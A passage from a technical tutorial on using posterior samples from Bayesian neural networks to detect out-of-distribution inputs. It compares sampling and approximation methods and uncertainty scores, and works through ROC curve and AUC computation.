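A check on the chains compared the variation within each chain with the variation across all of them. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, one chain showed nearly as much variation as all three, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. A long HMC chain can therefore produce varied predictions without visiting every mode. But the check used ID images, so it doesn't directly show whether the variance on OOD images is reliable.

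A small experiment in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) gives some reason for caution. The networks were fitted to a wavy curve and tested just outside the training range, where the HMC intervals were so narrow that they almost never contained the true curve. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chain could have explored the posterior poorly. The exact posterior may also have had low variance there, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

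### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed a cheaper sampler in 2011, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It uses a small random batch of training examples at each step, as ordinary training does, and adds random noise to the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \epsilon_t\left(\nabla \log p(w_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)\right) + \sqrt{2\epsilon_t}\,\xi_t$$

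- $w_t$ is the current setting of the weights, and $\epsilon_t$ is the step size.
- $\nabla \log p(w_t)$ pulls the weights towards values that are more probable under the prior.
- The sum pulls the weights towards values that fit the labels of the $n$ examples in the batch. The factor $N/n$ scales this pull up to the full training set of $N$ examples.
- $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 for every weight, and $\sqrt{2\epsilon_t}$ sets its size.

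Without the noise, this is ordinary training, which settles near a mode. The noise keeps the weights moving, so they spend more time at more probable settings. Suppose a single weight has a Gaussian posterior with a variance of 1, and each step uses all the data. The samples then have a variance of about 1.05 with a step size of 0.1, and about 1.005 with a step size of 0.01. Without noise, the weight converges to the mean and the variance is zero.

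Random batches also add error, with variance proportional to $\epsilon_t^2$, but the deliberate noise has variance $2\epsilon_t$, so it dominates when the steps are small. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* that the samples approach the exact posterior in the long run if the step size shrinks suitably. In practice, people often keep the step size constant and accept some error, since SGLD has no accept-or-reject step to correct it. Izmailov and colleagues used a constant step size, ran each chain for 10,000 passes over the data, and kept 900 samples. A chain may also stay near one mode for a long time, which lowers the variance on OOD inputs if other modes give different predictions.

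### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with a search for a simple distribution close to the posterior. The mean-field version gives each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean and a variance but no correlation with other weights. Training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $q$ is the approximation and $p$ is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit to the labels, averaged over random weights from $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises moving away from the prior. After training, a sample costs almost nothing to draw: one adds random noise to each mean. The method stores two numbers per weight, and Izmailov and colleagues needed only 800 passes over the data, including 500 to train the network from which it started.

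Leaving out correlations between weights can remove the difference in variance that identifies unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier linear model whose two features were always equal in training, the exact variance was about 0.01 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The training data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the weights have a strong negative correlation. The best mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent and gives each a variance of 1/101. The output variance is then 2/101, or about 0.02, at both inputs, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

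### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some hidden units at each training step. It normally stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time. Each run is treated as a posterior sample. The method needs one training run and no extra storage, and each sample requires one forward pass.

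The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that in a linear model with a fixed rate and regulariser, the uncertainty does not fall as the training set grows. The paper also shows that if dropout removes input features as well as hidden units, the variance cannot be small at both of two inputs with very different average predictions, however deep the network is. Some familiar inputs would then have high variance and be wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution.

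### Why shallow approximations miss the gap between clusters

If the training data form two clusters, a good detector should have higher variance for inputs between the clusters than for inputs inside them. Foong and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, neither mean-field Gaussians nor dropout can make the variance substantially higher between the clusters.

Their theorem for mean-field Gaussians concerns two inputs $p$ and $q$ and a point $r$ on the line between them. It applies in either of two cases:

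- the line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are;
- the line crosses the plane where one feature is zero at a right angle, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

In both cases,

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)] \le \operatorname{Var}[f(p)] + \operatorname{Var}[f(q)].$$

If dropout is not applied to the input features, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two inputs it is at most the larger of their two variances. If the clusters lie at −1 and 1 and the variance at each is 0.01, the variance at 0 cannot exceed 0.02 with mean-field Gaussians or 0.01 with dropout. A different prior or better training cannot raise these limits, because they hold for every distribution of these types.

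The reason lies in the output layer. Once the first-layer weights are fixed, and if the output weights $w_i$ are independent, the variance is

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other. Adding such curves can produce a valley between the clusters but never a hump. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, which makes a hump possible. With mean-field Gaussians the first layer is random too, and this adds a further term that obeys a looser limit.

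Foong and colleagues confirmed that the exact posterior does not have this problem. On two clusters of points in the plane, HMC and the matching Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with clearly more variance in the gap between the clusters than at the data. The two approximations gave variance as low in the gap as at the data.

In theory, depth removes the limit, because with two hidden layers both approximations can match any continuous average prediction and any continuous variance over a bounded region. But training did not find these solutions. In the gap, the standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers did not help. Mean-field training removed high variance in the gap even when it started from a solution that had it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

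They also tested whether the variance could pick out useful new examples from 11,934 records of a ship's propulsion system. Each model started with five labelled records and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest variance. The Gaussian process ended with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when it added records at random. One-hidden-layer networks did worse using the variance than choosing at random, with errors of 0.94 compared with 0.15 for mean-field Gaussians and 0.69 compared with 0.22 for dropout. The mean-field networks had skipped whole clusters near the centre of the data.

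The researchers consider the problem most serious for data with few features, where new points often lie between old ones. It may affect image classifiers less, but the failure shows that a method called Bayesian does not necessarily produce Bayesian variances.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network with weights $w^*$. It measures how steeply the log posterior falls as the weights move away from $w^*$, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature:

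$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $w^*$. The weights get a small variance where the posterior falls steeply. This Gaussian is exact for the linear models above, and it keeps the correlations that the mean-field version loses, but it describes only one mode. The matrix is also large, with a trillion entries for a million weights. Common simplifications keep only its diagonal, compress each layer's block into two smaller matrices (the Kronecker-factored version), or treat only the last layer as random.

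Samples from this Gaussian can give very wrong predictions. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) demonstrates this with a two-parameter model. The model's true posterior is lopsided, but the Gaussian is symmetric and extends into regions where the true posterior has almost no probability. Some samples from those regions fit the training data very badly. In a detector, such samples would raise the variance on ID inputs and make them harder to tell apart from OOD inputs.

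Their remedy is to replace the network with a linear function of its weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w^*) + J(x)(w - w^*)$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The usual shortcut for computing $H$ already assumes this linear model, so Immer and colleagues argue that predictions should use it too. The logits then have covariance $J(x)H^{-1}J(x)^{\top}$, which one can compute without drawing samples.

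### How Laplace limits confidence far away

An ordinary ReLU network becomes more confident as an input moves away from the origin. The network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its logits eventually grow in proportion to the input's distance from the origin. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in classifiers with two classes. If $v(x)$ is the variance of the linearised logit, the averaged confidence is approximately the sigmoid (the two-class version of softmax) of the absolute value of

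$$z(x) = \frac{f(x, w^*)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v(x)}}.$$

Far away, the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off. If only the last layer is random, with average weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the confidence approaches a limit no higher than

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

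where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights vary least. A similar limit holds when all layers are random.

Confidence can fail to flag a distant input even when its limit is below 100%. Suppose the logit at distance $\delta$ is $2\delta$ and its variance is $4\delta^2$. The averaged confidence is 78% at a distance of 1 and 83% at 100, compared with 88% and practically 100% for the ordinary network. The distant input still receives the higher confidence, so a score based on confidence would rank it as more familiar. The variance of the logit rises from 4 to 40,000, which easily separates the two inputs.

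Kristiadi and colleagues scored their experiments by confidence, and the results were mixed. In the table below, "far noise" means images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000, and SVHN is the dataset of house-number images.

| Method | MNIST, far noise (AUC) | CIFAR-10, far noise (AUC) | CIFAR-10, SVHN (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.958 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.096 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
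| Diagonal Laplace, all layers | 0.537 | 0.896 | 0.955 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace, all layers | 0.973 | 0.876 | 0.948 |

On MNIST, last-layer Laplace had an average confidence of 99.9% on the far noise, and the detector ranked nearly all of it as more familiar than real digits. The theorems don't cover these classifiers, which have ten classes rather than two. The researchers had also tuned the prior variance to make the networks uncertain about random noise, which makes the noise tests fairly easy. On SVHN, a dataset of real photographs, the gain over the ordinary network was small or absent.

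Last-layer Laplace takes very little compute. Fitting it on CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network. The Kronecker-factored version took 78 seconds to fit and 151 to predict with 20 samples.

### SWAG and deep ensembles

Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) also fits a Gaussian around one mode, but estimates it from the weights visited during training. It continues training a finished network with a constant learning rate and saves the weights after every pass over the data. The average of the saved weights is the centre of the Gaussian, and their spread gives the variances and some of the correlations. The method relies on the assumption that the random movement of the weights during training resembles sampling from the posterior. It needs a moderate amount of extra computation, but describing the correlations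 may require storing dozens of copies of the network.

A deep ensemble covers several posterior modes by training separate networks from different random starts. An ensemble of ten requires ten training runs, which can happen in parallel, and ten forward passes per input. Each network contributes one point near a mode, so the ensemble captures disagreement between modes but not the variation around each one.

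In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining the two approaches helps. They trained each model 30 times on images, film reviews or molecules, and formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks. They then added variation around each network with SWAG, last-layer Laplace or a more flexible version of it.

For single networks and small ensembles, the additions generally improved both ID predictions and the AUC for OOD detection. With 10 and 20 networks, they raised the AUC only very slightly and made ID predictions worse. On CIFAR-10, for instance, SWAG raised the average log probability of the correct label from −0.222 to −0.180 with one network, but lowered it from −0.139 to −0.143 with 20. The best method for OOD detection varied between datasets.

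Some of SWAG's benefit may come from averaging the weights rather than from sampling around the average. On the molecules, ensembles that used only the averaged weights detected OOD inputs better than full SWAG ensembles. Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles when there is enough memory, and last-layer Laplace when there is room for only a few networks.

### How close the cheap methods come to the reference

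Izmailov and colleagues compared the averaged predictions of several methods with HMC's. "Same class" is the share of images for which the method and HMC predict the same class. "Distance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Method | Same class, clean | Distance, clean | Same class, corrupted | Distance, corrupted |
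|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The deep ensemble came about as close to the reference as plain SGLD did, and both came closer than the mean-field method. This gives some support for treating ensembles as approximate posterior samples. All the methods were further from the reference on corrupted images, so results on clean images overstate how well they approximate it on unfamiliar ones. The comparison also concerns average predictions, and two methods with the same average can have very different variances.

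For OOD detection, the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 and used the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction as the score, rather than the variance. HMC had an AUC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble of 50. The ensemble used about 25,000 passes over the data, roughly two thousand times fewer than HMC. Much better sampling therefore improved detection only slightly, at least with this score. A detector that uses no posterior samples, and instead compares the network's internal features with those of the training classes by Mahalanobis distance, did better on both datasets, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.991.

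### Newer samplers

Recent work by Duffield and colleagues tries to combine the wide coverage of ensembles with proper sampling. They observe that ordinary training is Langevin sampling with the noise turned off, so adding the right amount of noise to each member of a deep ensemble turns it into a set of parallel chains. The user can keep the last parameter setting from each chain. In the long run, these settings follow the exact posterior, which is not guaranteed with a plain ensemble. In a toy example with several modes, a single chain did not move easily between them, while the parallel chains covered both the modes and the areas around them. Each step takes the same amount of computation as in ordinary training, though the chains may need more steps.

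*Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bruno, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) modifies SGLD by computing the gradient at weights shifted by a small random amount, then applying it to the original weights. This steers the chain towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the fit, without adding computation to each step. The paper reports strong results in several areas, including OOD detection. But the samples come from a distribution that favours flat regions, not from the original posterior, so arguments about the exact posterior's variance do not directly apply to them.

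### Choosing a method for a given budget

For a typical image classifier, a deep ensemble is a sensible first choice if at least five training runs are feasible. If only one trained network is available, last-layer Laplace takes the least compute, and the logit variance is the preferable score. HMC makes sense mainly for small networks or for checking other methods.

| Budget | Method | Cost of obtaining samples | Main risk for the variance |
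|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network and a few seconds | Last-layer Laplace | Seconds on small image datasets | Cannot recover differences lost in earlier layers |
| One trained network and more memory | Linearised Laplace on all layers | A pass over the data plus matrix calculations | Covers only one mode |
| One training run | Monte Carlo dropout | One run of the network per sample | Spread depends on the dropout rate; shallow networks miss gaps |
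| One training run and double the storage | Mean-field variational inference | Roughly one training run | Loses correlations between weights |
| One training run, extra passes and much storage | SWAG | 25 to 100 extra passes in Jordahn and colleagues' tests | Covers only one mode |
| 5 to 20 training runs | Deep ensemble | One training run per sample | Leaves out variation around each mode |
| Several very long training runs | Parallel SGLD chains | 10,000 passes per chain in Izmailov and colleagues' tests | Step-size errors and slow movement between modes |
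| A computing cluster, or a very small network | HMC | About 70,000 passes per sample on CIFAR-10 | Chains may miss parts of the posterior |

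## Turning the samples into one score

Each posterior sample gives an output for the same input, and the detector has to reduce these outputs to one number. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same inputs differently. Below, $M$ is the number of samples, and a bar over a symbol means an average over the samples.

### Regression outputs

The simplest case is a model that predicts a number. If sample $m$ predicts $f_m(x)$, the score is the ordinary sample variance:

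$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects for measuring the spread around the samples' own mean. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the ranking, because $M$ is the same for every input. The worked examples below divide by $M$ for simplicity.

Many regression networks also predict how noisy the label is, as a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the label $y$ into two parts:

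$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two samples predict 2 and 4, each with a noise variance of 3, the total predictive variance is 4. Noise accounts for 3 of this and disagreement between the samples for 1. The detector should use only the variance from disagreement.

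*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) credits this split to Stefan Depeweg and colleagues in 2018, and notes that researchers have mainly used it for regression. The split does not carry over directly to classes, which have no natural distances between them. Treating digit labels as numbers would make predictions divided between 3 and 8 count as far more uncertain than predictions divided between 3 and 4.

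### Class probabilities

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If sample $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, the law of total variance becomes

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)}\left(1-p_k^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(p_k^{(m)}-\bar p_k\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

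Adding up the epistemic terms of all the classes gives the summed class variance.

Two other common scores use entropy. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k$$

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual samples, which is the aleatoric part, leaves the mutual information:

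$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

Mutual information measures how much we would learn, on average, about which sample is right if we knew the input's true label. It is zero when all the samples make the same prediction, because the label wouldn't help us tell them apart.

The table compares the scores on three inputs to a classifier that chooses between "3" and "8", using four posterior samples.

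| Input | Probability of "3" | Variance | Average entropy (bits) | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digit | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown symbol | 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.2025 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Clear digit | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The table gives the variance for one class. The other class has the same variance, so the summed class variance of the unknown symbol is 0.405. The total variance per class is 0.25 for both the blurred digit and the unknown symbol. All of it is aleatoric for the blurred digit, but 0.2025 of it is epistemic for the unknown symbol.

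Predictive entropy is 1 bit for both inputs, so it does not separate them. This failure matters less when the in-distribution images are mostly clear, and predictive entropy often does as well as mutual information on standard benchmarks.

### Variance or mutual information?

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive both scores by defining epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning which sample is correct and predicting with it instead of the averaged probabilities. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, this reduction is the mutual information. If the loss is squared error, it is the summed class variance.

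If the loss counts wrong answers, the result measures disagreement about the most likely class. If two samples assign the class "3" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99, the result is zero because "3" is the most likely class in both, even though the variance is 0.038. This makes it a rather coarse score for OOD detection, and mutual information did best of the three scores in the paper's tests.

Variance and mutual information differ most when a class has a low average probability. Suppose the probabilities of a class under two samples are 0.4 and 0.6 for one input, and 0.001 and 0.039 for another. The variance is about 28 times smaller for the second input, but the mutual information is only 1.7 times smaller.

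Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, explain the difference with an approximation:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{\bar p_k}$$

The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely classes. Without this division, the variance of a class cannot exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$. In the paper's tests on retinal photographs, the most severe grade of disease had an average probability of about 0.06, which limits its variance to about 0.056.

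Toure and Stephens propose using the approximation itself as a score. On 7,948 retinal photographs, it ranked the images almost exactly as mutual information did. It is less accurate when the samples disagree strongly. For the unknown symbol above, it gives 0.58 bits instead of 0.71. The paper's warning check, based on how lopsided the samples are, would miss this error because the symbol's samples are symmetric. The score can also be too large when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 1.17 to 1.89 times the mutual information, depending on the method used to approximate the posterior.

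Sale and colleagues prefer variance for a different reason. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when every sample's probabilities shift by the same amount, because the spread has not changed. Variance meets this condition, unlike mutual information. Toure and Stephens answer that violating the condition is what makes a score sensitive to disagreement about rare classes. The argument is about what epistemic uncertainty should mean, and it doesn't settle which score detects OOD inputs better.

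### Saturation

Softmax weakens all of these classification scores by squeezing large differences between logits into tiny differences between probabilities. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "3" and "8", and the logit of "8" is always 0. One sample gives "3" a logit of 10 and another gives it 20, so the probabilities of "3" are 0.99995 and 0.999999998. The variance of the logits is 25, but the variance of the probabilities is about 0.0000000005.

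Logits of −1 and 1 differ much less, with a variance of 1, but the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.053. The two measures therefore rank these inputs in opposite orders. If all the samples are very confident about an OOD input, a score based on probabilities will miss it even if the logits vary widely.

The obvious remedy is to use the variance of the largest logit. The detector first finds the class $\hat y$ with the highest averaged probability and then compares the logit that each sample gives to this class:

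$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m\left(z_{\hat y}^{(m)} - \bar z_{\hat y}\right)^2$$

The logits should all come from the same class. If the largest logit is 10 for "7" in one sample and 10 for "2" in another, the variance of the largest logits is zero even though the predictions contradict each other.

Logit variance can also include differences that have no effect on the prediction. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the training labels cannot determine this constant. For example, two samples with logits of (12, 2) and (22, 12) make identical predictions, yet the variance of the largest logit is 25. Subtracting each sample's average logit removes the constant, and both pairs become (5, −5).

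### Raina's logit-disagreement scores

Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, measures the spread of the logits relative to their size. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take the logit of the predicted class from every sample, and replace any negative value with a tiny positive number, such as $10^{-15}$.
2. Divide each result by the total, which gives weights $\eta_m$ that add up to one.
3. Compute the disagreement score
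$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2}.$$

If all the logits are equal, $D$ equals $M$. If one sample's logit is much larger than the rest, $D$ is close to 1. A low value therefore suggests an OOD input, so the detector has to reverse the sign. For logits of 10 and 20, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 and $D$ is 1.8, below the maximum of 2. The saturated probabilities from the same two samples would give almost exactly 2.

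Raina also tests the entropy of the weights, which is low when the samples disagree, and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits, which is high when they disagree. All three scores did better than mutual information in most of the tests and about as well as predictive entropy.

A little algebra shows how $D$ relates to the variance:

$$D = \frac{M}{1 + v/\bar z^2}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the logits after the first step and $\bar z$ is their average. The score therefore depends on the average logit as well as on disagreement. With 500 samples and a variance of 4, $D$ is 495 if the average logit is 20 and 431 if it is 5. Some of the improvement over mutual information may come from OOD inputs having lower logits on average. Raina and Schmah later built scores from logits averaged over 500 samples. These scores ignore disagreement, and they also did well.

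The standard deviation of the logarithms is also too sensitive to the tiny number in the first step. If 499 samples have a logit of 10 and one has a negative logit, the score is about 1.65, but if the samples are split evenly between logits of 10 and 20, it is only 0.35. Raina regards negative logits as outliers, but a single outlier can dominate this score. The same negative logit lowers $D$ only from 500 to 499.

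For the CIFAR-10 network, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 to make the samples vary more. The scores in that test therefore measure the spread of the widened distribution rather than that of the fitted approximation to the posterior.

### Generative models

Raina borrowed the disagreement score from models that have no classes. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. Together they estimate $p(x \mid w)$, the likelihood of the image $x$ under a model with weights $w$. Unlike a classifier, the model needs no labels, and its training does not push it to discard features that are irrelevant to the class.

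A low likelihood might seem enough to identify an OOD image, but generative models sometimes give OOD images higher likelihoods than ID ones. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead draw posterior samples of the decoder's weights and check whether they agree on the likelihood. The direct counterpart of posterior sample variance is the variance of the log-likelihood:

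$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m\left(\log p(x \mid w_m) - \overline{\log p(x \mid w)}\right)^2$$

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use $D$ with likelihoods in place of logits. If $x$ were added to the training data, Bayes' theorem would reweight each posterior sample in proportion to $p(x \mid w_m)$. $D$ is the effective sample size after this reweighting, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that the reweighted set is equivalent to. A familiar image barely changes the weights, so $D$ stays close to $M$. This interpretation does not hold exactly for Raina's version because logits are not likelihoods.

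Using likelihoods makes the score saturate again. With two samples, $D$ falls only from 1.10 to 1.0001 as the difference between their log-likelihoods grows from 3 to 10, while the variance of the log-likelihood rises from 2.25 to 25.

Even so, the score worked much better than likelihood alone. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as the OOD images, the score's AUC was 0.904, compared with 0.557 for the log-likelihood. Sampling the encoder's weights as well raised the score's AUC to 0.921. In a harder test, the researchers trained on eight of the ten clothing classes and used the other two as OOD. The AUC was only 0.693, or 0.683 with a sampled encoder.

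They also tested the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, an earlier score that does contain the variance of the log-likelihood. It subtracts this variance from the average log-likelihood, and a low result suggests an OOD input. Its AUC was 0.541 on the handwritten digits. This is weak evidence against using the variance, because the score also includes the unreliable average, and they computed it from five separately trained models instead of posterior samples.

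### How many samples the score needs

A variance computed from a few samples is only a rough estimate. If the outputs are independent and roughly Gaussian with true variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate $s^2$ has a variance of $2\sigma^4/(M-1)$. Its typical relative error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}},$$

which is 71% for 5 samples, 47% for 10 and 6% for 500.

Errors of this size can seriously weaken a detector. Suppose every ID input has a true variance of 1 and every OOD input has a true variance of 2. The exact variances would separate the two groups perfectly, giving an AUC of 1. With five samples per input, an OOD input gets a higher variance estimate than an ID input only about 74% of the time, so the AUC falls to 0.74. With 500 samples, the AUC is practically 1 again.

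The formula is too optimistic when only a few samples disagree with the rest. If 10% of the posterior predicts something different for a shoe, five independent samples will all miss that 10% about 59% of the time, and the estimated variance will then be far too low. Successive samples from a Markov chain, such as HMC or SGLD, also tend to resemble each other, so 500 of them may be no more informative than a much smaller set of independent samples.

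Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, changed the number of samples in practice. Their score looks only at the two classes with the highest average probabilities, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and at the standard deviations of those probabilities, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$U = 1 - \bar p_1\left(1 - e^{-r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\bar p_1 - \bar p_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

In practice, the denominator also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. With average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the score is 0.10 if both standard deviations are 0.02, and 0.24 if they are 0.25 and 0.20. But the score doesn't measure disagreement alone. The blurred digit and the unknown symbol both score 1 because their top two classes are tied.

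The researchers trained classifiers on the house numbers in SVHN and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD images. One design was a last-layer ensemble, in which several output layers share the rest of the network. More output layers made detection worse. The AUC fell from 0.941 with 5 output layers to about 0.92 with 100, and the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the positives rose from 17% with 5 output layers to 24% with 10.

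This probably happens because an ensemble with 100 output layers is a different trained model, not a larger sample from the same distribution. Sampling error cannot explain it, since that shrinks as $M$ grows. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the average variance on ID images rose from 0.0024 with 5 output layers to 0.0058 with 100. More samples from a fixed distribution would have left it about the same. When the output layers disagree more on ID images, OOD images are harder to detect.

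When Gillis and colleagues combined the output layers with dropout, their score had an AUC of 0.934 however many output layers and dropout runs they used. A score that compares every pair of predictions improved slightly, from 0.911 with 5 samples to 0.916 with 100. They say their own score is stable because it uses only the top two classes, whose averages and spreads settle quickly.

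## Drawing the ROC curve and computing the AUC

To turn a score into a detector, someone picks a threshold and flags every input that scores at or above it. The right threshold depends on the use. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one unfamiliar scan, while a mail sorter that stops at every slightly odd digit is useless. Scores also have different scales, so a threshold of 0.1 on the variance of probabilities isn't equivalent to 0.1 on the variance of logits. Researchers therefore measure a score's performance at every threshold, so that their evaluation doesn't depend on choosing one.

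### Two rates

At any threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{flagged OOD inputs}}{\text{all OOD inputs}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{flagged ID inputs}}{\text{all ID inputs}}$$

These definitions treat OOD as the positive class, as does *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods. Raina and Schmah do the same but point out that some papers count ID inputs as the positives. The AUC is the same under both conventions if one also reverses the sign of the score. Other measures can change, including FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives.

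### A curve from nine inputs

Suppose a digit classifier gives five ID inputs variances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20, and four OOD inputs variances of 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. The groups overlap, since one ID input has a variance of 0.20 and one OOD input has only 0.04. With a threshold above every variance, the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one input at a time, each OOD input it passes raises the TPR by 1/4, and each ID input raises the FPR by 1/5.

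| Threshold | Input that this adds | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.40 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | OOD | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | OOD | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | ID | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | OOD | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | ID | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | OOD | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.03 | ID | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.02 | ID | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | ID | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these ten points with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and joins them with straight lines. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the analysis of radar signals in the 1940s. The curve steps up at each OOD input and right at each ID input. With a good score, most of the upward steps come first, so the curve runs close to the top left corner.

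The AUC is the area under the staircase, which here consists of three rectangles. The curve has a height of 0.50 while the FPR goes from 0 to 0.2, a height of 0.75 from 0.2 to 0.4, and a height of 1 from there on:

$$0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.85$$

### Counting pairs instead

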